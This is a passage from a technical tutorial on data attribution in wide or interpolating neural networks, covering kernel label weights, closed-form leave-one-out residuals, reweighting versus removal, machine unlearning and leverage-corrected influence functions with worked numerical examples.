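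An engineer can avoid the substitution error by using label weights that match how training ended. With starting outputs of zero, exact interpolation divides the part of k(x) along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue κ. If training penalised the distance from the starting parameters with strength λ, the divisor is κ + λ. If training stopped at time t with learning rate η, each part is divided by κ and then multiplied by 1 − e^(−ηκt), as the solution in Lee and colleagues' paper implies. In both of these cases, the weighted sum of labels equals the linear model's prediction exactly, even though the residuals are not zero.

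For the near-duplicates, a penalty with λ = 0.1 reduces the label weights to 0.72 and −0.19. These weights describe a network trained with that penalty, so using them for an unpenalised network would introduce a different error.

Label weights also change during training. Zhang and Zhang flipped 40% of the training labels and used the time-dependent formula to track the most influential training images for 1,000 test images. Correctly labelled images dominated at first. Mislabelled ones then took over, but their influence later declined.

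### The closed-form leave-one-out residual

The kernel formula also gives the output at a training example for a model trained without that example. When the starting outputs are zero, multiplying the vector of labels by the matrix A = K(K + λI)⁻¹ gives the fitted outputs. The diagonal entry Aᵢᵢ is the leverage of example i, which measures how strongly the fitted output at xᵢ depends on that example's own label.

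Let f₋ᵢ be the model trained without example i. If the label yᵢ happened to equal f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), adding the example would not change the model. Moving the label from f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) to its real value moves the fitted output by Aᵢᵢ times the change in the label. Rearranging gives the leave-one-out residual:

f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) − yᵢ = rᵢ / (1 − Aᵢᵢ)

Statisticians have known this result for single outputs since the 1970s. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, extend it to several classes without regularisation. Without a penalty, a model that interpolates the data has residuals of 0 and leverages of 1, so the formula becomes 0/0. But both parts shrink in proportion to λ, and their ratio has a finite limit:

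f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) − yᵢ = −[K⁻¹y]ᵢ / [K⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

For the second example in the two-parameter model, λ = 0.01 gives a residual of −0.0098 and a leverage of 0.9951. Dividing the residual by one minus the leverage, before rounding, gives −2.01. Without a penalty, the second formula gives exactly −2, the held-out residual found earlier by retraining. For the first example it gives 0.6, and multiplying this by the label weight of 0.5 gives the known removal effect of +0.3. If the starting outputs are not zero, y − f₀(X) replaces y.

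The formula also handles the redundant third point, x = 2 with label 2.5. Three points on a line have linearly dependent gradients, so K has no inverse. For this case, Bachmann and colleagues' limit replaces K⁻¹ with the projection onto the directions that K maps to zero. The only such direction here is proportional to (1, −2, 1). Its dot product with the labels (1, 2.5, 4) is zero, so all three leave-one-out residuals are zero, unlike those of the two-point training set.

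The removal effect is the label weight times the leave-one-out residual, so one matrix inverse is enough to compute it for every training example. Computing that inverse can still take a lot of memory. For 50,000 examples and a single output, K has 2.5 billion entries, or 20 gigabytes at eight bytes each. With ten outputs per example, the full matrix has 100 times as many entries.

Bachmann and colleagues used the formula to predict test performance. For a five-layer network of infinite width, the leave-one-out loss and accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 closely followed the test loss and accuracy with as few as 500 training examples. They also did so when some of the labels were random.

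Bachmann and colleagues also retrained only the top layer of four networks pretrained on ImageNet, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Leave-one-out accuracy was within 1.2 percentage points of test accuracy for all four. For ResNet18, leave-one-out accuracy was 67.5% and test accuracy was 67.2%. These comparisons use averages over thousands of examples, so they do not show that the predicted effect of removing any particular image is correct.

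### Tests on wide networks

Zhang and Zhang compared removal effects for individual examples with the results of retraining. They also proved two theorems about when a kernel model gives the same answers as a network. The theorems apply to the penalised two-layer networks from the previous section, with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. Training uses squared loss and changes only the first layer.

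According to the first theorem, a sufficiently wide network with a small enough initialisation makes almost the same prediction as the kernel model, with high probability. The second extends this to the change in test loss after removing a training example, provided both models' outputs are bounded. Both theorems require 0 < λ < √n. Zhang and Zhang attribute the equivalence at λ = 0 to earlier work by Arora and colleagues.

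The theorem requires a width that grows with n⁸, which for 5,000 examples is about 4 × 10²⁹ before counting any other factors. The initialisation must also shrink with λ, so halving λ multiplies the required width by at least 256. No practical network is this wide, so support for using the formula at realistic widths has to come from experiments.

In their main experiments, Zhang and Zhang trained networks with 10,000 to 80,000 hidden neurons to distinguish sevens from nines in MNIST or cars from planes in CIFAR-10. Each training set had 5,000 images. They retrained the networks, leaving out one image at a time, and compared the actual changes in test loss with the kernel model's predictions.

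| Hidden neurons | MNIST: Pearson | MNIST: Spearman | CIFAR-10: Pearson | CIFAR-10: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.934 | 0.968 | 0.858 |
| 20,000 | 0.980 | 0.953 | 0.981 | 0.867 |
| 40,000 | 0.987 | 0.957 | 0.990 | 0.915 |
| 80,000 | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.961 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted and actual values follow a straight line. The Pearson and Spearman correlations rise with width on both datasets, as the theory predicts. This is strong evidence that the theory holds for shallow, very wide networks. Zhang and Zhang's plots for the widest networks cover only the 40 most influential training images. If the correlations are based on the same selection, they show little about images with small effects, which are harder to rank.

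### Fitted substitutes for deep networks

In a deep network of ordinary width, the kernel at the starting parameters may describe the trained network poorly. Two methods instead take features or gradients from the trained network and fit a simpler model on top of them. Both divide the prediction into kernel contributions, aᵢK(x, xᵢ), rather than labels times label weights. The choice affects the scores considerably, even when the model is the same. For the near-duplicates with both labels equal to 1 and starting outputs of zero:

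| Quantity | First example | Second example | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label weight × label | 5.276 | −4.724 | 0.553 |
| Kernel contribution | 0.302 | 0.251 | 0.553 |
| Removal effect | −0.053 | +0.047 | not the prediction |

The label weights show that the prediction is very sensitive to each label. The kernel contributions make both examples look moderately helpful. But removing either one barely changes the prediction, because the other has the same label and almost the same gradient.

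**Representer points.** Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, apply the kernel division to a network's last layer. This layer multiplies a feature vector h(x), computed by the earlier layers, by a weight matrix to produce the logits. If training reaches a point where the gradient is zero, with a penalty of λ times the squared length of the last layer's weights, the logits are

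Σᵢ αᵢ h(xᵢ) · h(x), where αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) × (slope of the loss at example i)

Each term is the contribution of one training example. It is large when the example's features resemble those of the test input and the loss on that example still has a slope. The slope shrinks as the fit improves, but dividing by λ can keep the contribution from vanishing. The formula does not apply when λ = 0.

An engineer can train the network with this penalty from the start, using the labels as targets. To explain an existing network, Yeh and colleagues in practice freeze the earlier layers and refit the last layer with the penalty. They use the existing network's outputs as targets instead of the labels, so that the refitted model behaves like the original. In a classifier, αᵢ is then the difference between the original and refitted probabilities, divided by 2λn. The scores therefore measure how each training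 image helps the new layer reproduce the original network's outputs, and they depend on the labels only through the labels' effect on the original network.

For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.001, Yeh and colleagues reconstructed the softmax outputs with a correlation of almost 1 on both training and test images. However, most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and in that case a reconstruction can get a high Pearson correlation just by being near the correct extreme. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurately the method reconstructs uncertain predictions.

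After a refit of about 7 seconds, the method scored all the training images for one CIFAR-10 test image in 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. Influence functions also returned zero for every training image on more than 300 of 1,000 test images, while representer values did not have this problem. The method gains this speed by ignoring how training examples shaped the earlier layers. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes this limitation and contrasts the method with influence functions, which can use the whole model.

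**Tangent-kernel surrogates.** Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, use gradients from all the layers. They compute a kernel from the trained network and fit a linear classifier on the kernel values:

logit for class c = Σᵢ W꜀ᵢ κ(x, xᵢ) + b꜀

Example i contributes W꜀ᵢ κ(x, xᵢ) plus an equal share of the constant b꜀. The main kernel adds the gradient products across classes and divides by the gradient lengths. This gives one similarity score per pair of examples, which saves memory.

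This classifier is fitted to the training labels, whereas Yeh and colleagues' refitted layer is fitted to the network's outputs. The fitting doesn't force the classifier to agree with the network, so agreement is evidence about the kernel. Engel and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the correct class. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 across eight combinations of network and dataset. If there are no ties, a value of 0.70 means that the classifier and the network order 85% of pairs of test inputs the same way.

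Test accuracy would have been a poor substitute for rank correlation. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, surrogates based on two kernels both came within about 0.3 percentage points of the network's accuracy, but their rank correlations with the network were 0.776 and 0.407.

Computing the main kernel for ResNet18 took 389 hours. Projecting the gradients onto 10,240 random directions cut the time to 1.12 hours and lowered the rank correlation only to 0.737. Engel and colleagues recommend the projected version when the number of outputs is small.

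They also trained a network on images in which a yellow square accompanied a false label. They flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. Using the main kernel, this rule found every altered test image with 99.99% precision. A version without the division by gradient lengths did almost as well, although its surrogate's rank correlation with the network was only 0.125 on the altered images. A kernel that reconstructs the network's predictions poorly can therefore still be good enough to find similar examples.

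In Engel and colleagues' plots, no small group of training images dominated a prediction. They suggest that dividing by the gradient lengths is partly why the contributions are spread out, and warn that showing only the highest-scoring images can mislead.

### Conditions for the label formula

The label-weight formula applies only when the network is wide enough that its kernel barely changes during training. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps, and found that the relative change in the kernel shrank roughly in proportion to 1/width. An engineer can measure this change by computing the kernel K on a sample of training examples before and after training. If K has changed substantially, no single kernel gives the right weights, and the engineer needs to add up contributions over the training path.

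The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whose steps are combinations of output gradients. Adam, a common alternative, rescales each parameter's step separately. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training, Adam acts much like an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which leads to a different kernel. They cite concurrent work finding that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

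K must also be well conditioned, meaning that its smallest eigenvalues are not too close to zero. Near-duplicate training examples can make K poorly conditioned, and so can using a model only just large enough to fit its data. Bachmann and colleagues varied the number of random features in a model trained on 5,000 MNIST images, and the leave-one-out loss spiked when the number of features was close to the number of examples. The sum of absolute label weights, multiplied by the largest training gap, indicates how much poor conditioning matters for a particular test input.

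The loss should be squared loss. With cross-entropy, the logits grow and can move the network outside the range where its linear expansion holds. Even a linear model trained with cross-entropy matches the minimum-norm solution at best in direction. Lai and Muthukumar's condition for an exact match in direction, under losses with exponential tails, is that every entry of K⁻¹y has the same sign as its ±1 label, which an engineer can check directly.

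### Comparing the reconstruction with the network

Even if all these conditions seem to hold, the engineer should compare the reconstructed outputs with the network's real ones on inputs outside the training set. At a training input xᵢ, the vector k(xᵢ) is a column of K, so the label weights are 1 for example i and 0 for all the others. The formula then returns the label of example i whatever the kernel, so it matches any network that fits its training data.

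On new inputs, the engineer should check the size of the differences as well as the correlation. If the typical difference is 0.05, a claimed contribution of 0.02 is hard to trust, even if the reconstruction ranks the inputs correctly. A close match supports the kernel model as a description of the network's outputs, but it doesn't show that the individual contributions are correct. In the near-duplicate example, two sets of contributions add up to exactly the same prediction, and neither resembles the removal effects.

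## Choosing between removing, reweighting and relabelling an example

An engineer who asks how much a training example mattered may want to know what the model would predict if the example were removed, given less weight or relabelled. They may also want to divide the prediction among the training examples. When an example has low leverage, the derivative of the prediction with respect to the example's loss weight gives nearly the same answer as removing it. At exact interpolation, leverage is 1 and the derivative no longer approximates the effect of removal.

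Suppose we train a linear model to convergence on two examples, labelled 1 and −1, with starting outputs of zero, squared loss and no regularization penalty. The gradient kernel is 1 between each example and itself and 0.5 between the two examples. Between a test point x and the first and second examples, it is 0.8 and 0.6. The label weights K⁻¹k(x) are then 0.667 and 0.267, so the prediction is 0.667 − 0.267 = 0.4.

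| Quantity | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Effect of a small change in loss weight | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of raising the label by 1 | +0.667 | +0.267 |
| Share when labels split the prediction | +0.667 | −0.267 |
| Share when contributions over training split it | +1.6 | −1.2 |

A model trained on the second example alone predicts 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6, which is 1.0 lower than 0.4. An example's contribution over training is the total change its gradient steps made to the prediction. With a fixed kernel, these totals equal the kernel contributions from the previous section. Here K⁻¹y is (2, −2), so the contributions are 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and −2 × 0.6 = −1.2. The entries of K⁻¹y are larger in magnitude than the labels because every step that raises the first output also raises the second, and training has to undo this.

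Both splits add up to 0.4, whereas the removal effects add up to −0.6.

### Removal as a change of label

The leave-one-out formula in the previous section implies that removing an example has the same effect as changing its label to the held-out output. For the first example, that output is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, so removal is equivalent to changing the label from 1 to −0.5, which changes the prediction by −1.5 × 0.667 = −1.0. Flipping the label to −1 changes the label by −2 and the prediction by −1.33.

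For most correctly labelled examples, a model trained on the rest of the data predicts the label fairly well. Suppose the label is 1 and the held-out output is 0.9. Removing the example amounts to changing its label by 0.1. Flipping the label to −1 changes it by 2, so flipping has 20 times the effect. If the label of 1 is a mistake and the held-out output is close to −1, removing the example has almost the same effect as correcting its label.

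*Datamodels* (2022) found that mislabelling training images changes predictions more easily than removing them. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, mislabelling 35 training images chosen for that image was enough to flip the prediction. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) compared relabelling and removal directly, using influence estimates to find a small set of examples whose relabelling or removal would flip one prediction. The table gives the average set sizes, using the better of two algorithms for removal.

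| Dataset | Training examples | Examples to relabel | Examples to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 67.0 | 440.4 |
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 138.5 | 636.8 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 49.3 | 411.6 |

Flipping a prediction by removal took between 4.6 and 8.3 times as many examples as flipping it by relabelling. When Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels and looked at misclassified test points, the ratio fell to about two on all three datasets. This would be expected if many of the selected examples were mislabelled, but the test points also differed. The models were logistic regressions with an L2 penalty (weight decay), which do not interpolate. Relabelling a selected set and retraining flipped the prediction in only 51% to 87% of cases, depending on the dataset and features.

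### Why the weight has no effect until it reaches zero

Reweighting multiplies an example's loss by a number q. If a model fits every label exactly, every loss is zero for any q, so the solution for equal weights also solves the reweighted problem. Other solutions exist, but gradient descent still reaches the same one because a weight changes the length of an example's steps, not their direction. The parameters therefore remain a combination of the same output gradients, and only one such combination fits every label.

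Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that weighted and unweighted training from the same starting point reach the same solution in linear models with linearly independent inputs. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) This holds even if the weights change during training, as long as the training loss goes to zero. For sufficiently wide networks, they prove that the weighted and unweighted outputs differ by an amount that vanishes as the width grows, provided each example's weight settles at a positive value.

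Whole-number weights make the result easier to picture. A weight of 3 is the same as including the example three times, as Wang, Chatterji and colleagues point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2022), and a curve that passes through a point also passes through three copies of it.

At a weight of exactly zero, the first label no longer constrains the model, and gradient descent finds the shortest parameter vector that fits the second label. The prediction is 0.4 for every positive weight and −0.6 at zero. Removing the example therefore lowers the prediction by 1, but the derivative at a weight of 1 is zero and contains no information about this drop.

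The jump appears only in the limit of unlimited training. A small weight slows down the fitting of its example, so at any finite step the prediction changes smoothly with the weight. With gradient descent from zero and a learning rate of 0.1, the example gives:

| Weight of first example | Prediction after 200 steps | After 10,000 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.4 |
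| 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.400 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | −0.459 | 0.399 | 0.4 |
| 0 | −0.600 | −0.600 | −0.6 |

Setting the weight to zero after training does not reproduce the jump. The trained model already fits the second label, so further training on that example alone leaves the prediction at 0.4. The engineer has to retrain from the start to get −0.6.

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain examples. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proves that when a model fits its training data exactly, any method that updates it using only loss gradients and random noise does nothing except add the noise. The original model also minimises the loss on the retained data, so low loss cannot define successful removal. The paper instead defines the goal as the simplest model that fits the retained data,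 such as the one with the shortest parameter vector.

Their method searches for a simpler model while moving only in directions perpendicular to the output gradients of the retained examples, which leaves those outputs unchanged to first order. In the two-point example, the trained parameters are twice the first gradient minus twice the second. Removing the part perpendicular to the second gradient leaves the negative of the second gradient, which predicts −0.6, the same as retraining. For deep networks the linear approximation holds only for small steps, so the method alternates these steps with ordinary training on the retained data.

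### Importance weights in deep networks

Engineers often use importance weights to correct for rare classes, or for training data that differ from the data the model will run on. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton tested how much these weights change realistic networks. They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256, and recorded what fraction of test images the network classified as dogs.

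Early in training, the weights strongly affected this fraction. The effect faded as training continued, and for most weightings the result eventually became indistinguishable from that of no weighting. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on the class, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starts. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine random starts for each weighting, which favours higher agreement in the first figure. Even so, the comparison provides no evidence that a 256-fold weight affects the predicted class more than the random seed does.

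The result held when they flipped 5% of the training labels, and when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. But the effect of the loss weights faded slowly, and began to fade long after training accuracy reached 100%. The networks with the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. Engineers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so many deployed models still depend on their loss weights.

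*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains the effect of reweighting early in training with a simplified model trained on squared loss. The time the model takes to learn a distinction between classes is inversely proportional to how strongly that distinction appears in the weighted labels. Weights change these times but not the final outputs. In a small MNIST experiment with two classes of 100 images and two of 10, a network trained without weights separated the large classes by step 40 and the small ones only at step 183. With weights, the network improved on all four classes at similar rates by step 70.

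When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the networks assigned more images to the other class. This effect lasted, and weighting the smaller class more heavily did not correct it. Because these experiments changed whole classes, they test how weighting and removal differ in general but don't measure the effect of changing a single example.

An L2 penalty partly restored the effect of the weights. In the two-point example with λ = 0.01, the prediction is 0.39 at equal weights and −0.16 when the first weight is 0.01. The output at the first example then drops to 0.15, far from its label of 1, so the weight matters because the model no longer fits that label. Zhai and colleagues prove a general version for wide networks with squared loss. If the penalised training loss is below ε, the predictions differ from those of the unpenalised, unweighted network by at most an amount proportional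 to √ε. A penalty strong enough to make the weights matter much therefore also prevents a close fit.

Dropout, which sets random hidden units to zero during training, did not restore the effect of the example weights. Byrd and Lipton suggest that an L2 penalty works because it prevents the very large parameters that cross-entropy training otherwise produces, whereas dropout does not prevent them. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, restored some of the effect. In a residual network, the example weights still mattered after 1,000 epochs with batch normalisation, but not without it. The reason is unclear, since the last layer's parameters still grew large.

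Example weights also keep their effect when a model cannot separate the classes. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves this for the non-separable part of a dataset under a linear classifier. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) finds the same in last-layer retraining, where the data are often inseparable. The best weights in that setting depend on how overparameterised the layer is.

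### Losses with polynomial tails

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the argument from squared loss does not apply to it directly. Let the margin m be the logit times its ±1 label. For large margins, logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight q turns it into

q e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln q))

A weight of 256 thus has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. Margins grow without limit as training continues, so this fixed shift becomes negligible. For linearly separable data, Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters converge in direction to the maximum-margin classifier for any positive weights. This classifier makes the smallest margin as large as possible.

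The convergence is slow. Their bound on the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. A classifier with a loss of 0.0001 on an example has a margin of only 9.2, so a shift of 5.5 is still large by comparison. Even a classifier that fits its training set closely may therefore depend on the weights given to its training examples.

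Wang and colleagues argue that the exponential tail of the loss, and not overparameterisation, makes weights ineffective. They propose a loss that falls like 1/m^α once the margin is large. With α = 1, a weight of 4 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 4, and this factor does not become negligible as margins grow. For linear classifiers, they prove that the parameters converge to the direction that minimises

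Σᵢ qᵢ / mᵢ^α, with every margin positive

This direction depends on the weights. In the two-point example with α = 1, the test point moves from the positive class to the negative class when the first weight falls below 0.12. Under logistic loss, no positive weight changes the test point's class in the limit.

Even with a polynomial tail, reweighting differs from removal, because any positive weight still forces the first example onto the correct side of the boundary. If we scale the parameters to length 1, the test output approaches −0.23 as the weight approaches zero, but removing the example gives −0.6.

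Wang and colleagues also trained networks past 100% training accuracy on two image datasets with skewed groups. The weighted polynomial loss beat weighted cross-entropy on both, by as much as 9% in test accuracy, although results on the CIFAR-10 task varied a lot between runs. Cross-entropy with undersampling, which removes examples from the larger groups, was a strong baseline. These experiments measured accuracy under a changed mix of classes or groups, not the quality of attribution scores. Using the new loss also means training a different model, so the resulting attribution scores cannot be used to explain an existing network trained with cross-entropy.

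### From purpose to quantity

The held-out residual is the most useful quantity for finding mislabelled data, because an interpolating model has zero training loss on correct and incorrect labels alike. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) reports that ranking 4,147 emails by an estimate of this held-out error exposed flipped labels faster than ranking them by training loss. The estimate used the derivative with respect to the loss weight. This worked for logistic regression, but the derivative would be zero at interpolation.

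Results on harder data are weaker. For one misclassified test image from each dataset, *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) lists the ten most harmful training images. All ten had flipped labels on MNIST, but only three did on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. With 20% of the labels flipped, ten random images would include at least three flipped ones about a third of the time, so the CheXpert result is weak evidence that the method detects flipped labels. Once the engineer has found an error, multiplying the label weight by the change in the label gives the effect of correcting it. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports making such corrections in practice, by flipping suspect preference labels and retraining the reward model that had learned from them.

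For unlearning, the target is the effect of removing the whole group of examples, measured by retraining from the start. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes untraining, which removes the influence of particular examples, from removing a whole concept or behaviour. After untraining, a model may still classify the removed examples correctly because similar ones remain. Removing a concept means removing every example of it, and the effects of removing each example alone can badly understate the result. For the near-duplicate pair in the previous section, the individual effects were −0.053 and +0.047, but removing both examples takes the prediction from 0.553 to zero.

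If the shares must add up to the prediction, the choice of method depends on what should receive credit. Splitting by labels credits the labels, but the result depends on how the engineer codes them. If the second label in the two-point example were 0 instead of −1, its share would be zero, although removing the example would still change the prediction by +0.13. Contributions over training avoid this problem, but they can be large and partly cancel, as 1.6 and −1.2 do. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages the effect of adding an example over every order in which the examples could be added. It gives 0.9 and −0.5, which also add up to 0.4, but computing it exactly requires a model for every subset of the data.

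Someone who wants to contest a decision usually needs to know what change to the data would have reversed it. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) looks for the smallest set of examples whose removal flips a prediction, which suits a dispute about whether the data should have been used at all. Yang and colleagues look for the smallest set to relabel, which suits a dispute about wrong labels. To explain how training produced the output, contributions over training are the better choice, and the engineer should report both positive and negative ones. In the two-point example, listing only the first example's contribution of 1.6 would leave out most of what determined the prediction of 0.4.

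## Using influence functions when training loss is near zero

An influence function measures how a trained model responds to a small change in the weight of one example's loss. Engineers extrapolate from that response to estimate the effect of removing the example. When training loss is near zero, this estimate is usually far too small. Dividing the estimate by one minus the example's leverage can correct it, but only if a penalty during training kept the model's fit slightly short of exact.

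### Derivation from the optimality condition

Suppose example i has weight q in the loss and every other example has weight 1. Training then minimises

Σⱼ ℓⱼ(θ) + (q − 1) ℓᵢ(θ)

with any weight decay counted as part of the loss. Let θ(q) be the parameters that training reaches. Writing them as a function of q assumes a unique minimum, because otherwise the weight does not determine the parameters. If training has also converged, the gradient at θ(q) is zero:

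Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θ(q)) + (q − 1) ∇ℓᵢ(θ(q)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to q and setting q = 1 gives

H dθ/dq + ∇ℓᵢ = 0

where H is the Hessian of the total loss. If H has an inverse, dθ/dq = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. Removing the example lowers q from 1 to 0, so the first-order estimate of the change in the output at x is

∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Papers that average the loss over n examples describe the same removal as a weight change of −1/n.

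*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* assumes that the loss is strictly convex, so that it has a unique minimum and an invertible Hessian. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty meets this assumption, but an overparameterised network usually doesn't because its loss has many minima joined by flat directions. Engineers also often stop training before the gradient reaches zero. Even when every assumption holds, the estimate uses the slope at q = 1 to extrapolate linearly to q = 0.

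### The estimate and the removal effect in kernel form

For a linear model with squared loss and a penalty of (λ/2) times the squared distance from the starting parameters, H is the Gauss-Newton matrix plus λI. (In a network, this form ignores the part of the Hessian that contains second derivatives of the output.) A standard matrix identity then turns ∇f(x)ᵀH⁻¹∇f(xᵢ) into the label weight wᵢ(x), the i-th entry of (K + λI)⁻¹k(x). Since the loss gradient is rᵢ∇f(xᵢ), this gives

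influence estimate = wᵢ(x) × training residual

As before, the removal effect is the label weight times the leave-one-out residual. The influence estimate uses the training residual instead, which equals the leave-one-out residual times one minus the leverage, so the estimate equals the removal effect times the same factor. The estimate is 90% of the removal effect at a leverage of 0.1 and 1% at a leverage of 0.99.

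In the two-point example from the previous section, the influence estimate is about 76 times too small. The labels are 1 and −1, the kernel between the two examples is 0.5, and the test point has kernel values of 0.8 and 0.6 with them. With the squared (ridge) penalty above set to λ = 0.01, the prediction is 0.392 and the first example has a training residual of −0.0196. Multiplying this residual by the example's label weight, 0.660, gives an influence estimate of −0.0129. Retraining without the example gives a prediction of −0.594, so the true removal effect is −0.986. The example's leverage is 0.98688, and dividing the influence estimate by one minus the leverage, or 0.0131, recovers the true effect.

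| Ridge penalty λ | Training residual | Influence estimate | One minus leverage | True removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.667 | −0.231 | 0.533 | −0.433 |
| 0.1 | −0.167 | −0.101 | 0.115 | −0.879 |
| 0.01 | −0.0196 | −0.0129 | 0.0131 | −0.986 |
| 0.0001 | −0.00020 | −0.00013 | 0.00013 | −0.9999 |

As the penalty weakens, the effect of removing the example approaches −1 while the influence estimate approaches zero. With λ = 0.01, lowering the example's weight from 1 to 0.1 moves the prediction only from 0.392 to 0.288, because even a small weight is enough to hold the output near its label. Almost 90% of the drop happens between a weight of 0.1 and zero, so the estimate, which uses the slope at a weight of 1, captures almost none of it.

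### Why the correction fails for an exact fit

Without a penalty, the training residual is 0 and the leverage is 1, so the corrected estimate is 0/0. A tiny λ also causes trouble in practice, because the residual in the example is about 2λ and single-precision numbers near 1 are spaced roughly 10⁻⁷ apart. Once λ is below that spacing, the stored residual is mostly rounding error, and the division magnifies it. For an exact fit, the engineer should instead use the limit given earlier for the leave-one-out residual, which leads to the correct removal effect of −1.0.

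The correction also assumes that the penalty alone caused the residual. If the engineer stopped training early and the first residual was −0.03 instead of −0.0196, dividing by 0.0131 would give a removal effect of −1.51. An error of about 0.01 in the residual would therefore cause an error of about 0.5 in the removal effect. When the leverage is close to 1, it is safer to compute the residuals that the penalised kernel model would have, −λ(K + λI)⁻¹y, than to use the network's measured residuals.

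### Bounds on the error

Zhang and Zhang prove a lower bound on the error of influence functions for very wide two-layer networks. If κ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K, the error in the estimated change in test loss is at least

κ/(κ + λ) × |true change| − ½ wᵢ(x)² × (leave-one-out residual)²

The fraction κ/(κ + λ) is a lower bound on the leverage. Along each eigenvector of K, the model fits a share of the labels equal to the eigenvalue divided by the eigenvalue plus λ. An example's leverage is a weighted average of these shares. The final subtracted term appears because squared test loss is a curved function of the output, so a bound on the output itself would not include it.

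In the two-point example the smallest eigenvalue is 0.5, so at λ = 0.01 the fraction is 0.98, and influence functions must miss at least 98% of the change in the output. Under weak regularisation, then, they fail whichever method an engineer uses to invert the Hessian. Zhang and Zhang compared the fraction with the average error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for λ between 1/16 and 16, and found that it followed the error well. The bound can still be loose, and it is of little use when K has an eigenvalue near zero, even if most examples have high leverage.

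Their upper bound depends on how common an example's type is. They assume that the data fall into tight clusters and that a fraction p of the examples belongs to example i's cluster. The main part of the relative error is then at most proportional to 1/√p, so quadrupling a cluster's share halves the bound. The proof requires a penalty that is strong compared with the spread of the clusters, which excludes most networks near interpolation. In experiments, though, Zhang and Zhang estimated the density of the data around each training image and found larger errors in sparse regions whether λ was large or small.

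Leverage explains this pattern. In the two-point example with λ = 0.1, each example has a leverage of 0.89. With the same penalty, each of the near-duplicates used earlier, whose kernel value is 0.99, has a leverage of 0.52, because each label helps determine the output at the other input.

High leverage can distort the ranking of training images as well as the size of their estimated influence. Suppose removing a rare image changes a prediction by −0.5 and its leverage is 0.99, while removing a common image changes it by −0.02 and its leverage is 0.5. The influence estimates are −0.005 and −0.01, so the common image wrongly ranks first. Rare images may also matter most. When Zhang and Zhang sorted training images by the effect of removing them, the planes with little effect mostly had daylight or airport backgrounds, while the influential ones had more varied backgrounds, such as grassland,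 dusk and midnight.

### Rescaled influence functions

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) applies the leverage correction to classifiers and to the removal of many examples at once. It starts from the Newton step, which replaces the Hessian of the original loss with the Hessian of the loss on the remaining examples. For a linear model with squared loss, this step gives the exact effect of removing one example. Statisticians have known since 1981 that it is also very accurate for logistic regression.

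A Newton step normally needs a new matrix inverse for every set of removed examples. But if removing one example subtracts a single product aaᵀ from the Hessian, then

(H − aaᵀ)⁻¹a = H⁻¹a / (1 − aᵀH⁻¹a)

so the original inverse is enough. For logistic regression the correction divides the influence estimate by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ = p(1 − p) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ is the leverage and p is the predicted probability. To predict the effect of removing a set, Rubinstein and Hopkins add up the corrected estimates of its members.

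They tested the method on logistic regression with mild L2 regularisation. The inputs were features from pretrained networks, except for the spam data, which used word counts.

| Dataset | Features | Training examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 (natural or artificial sounds) | 512 | 1,600 | 83.0% |
| Cats and dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 80.9% |
| Cars and trucks | 2,048 | 9,600 | 92.7% |
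| Dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 98.3% |
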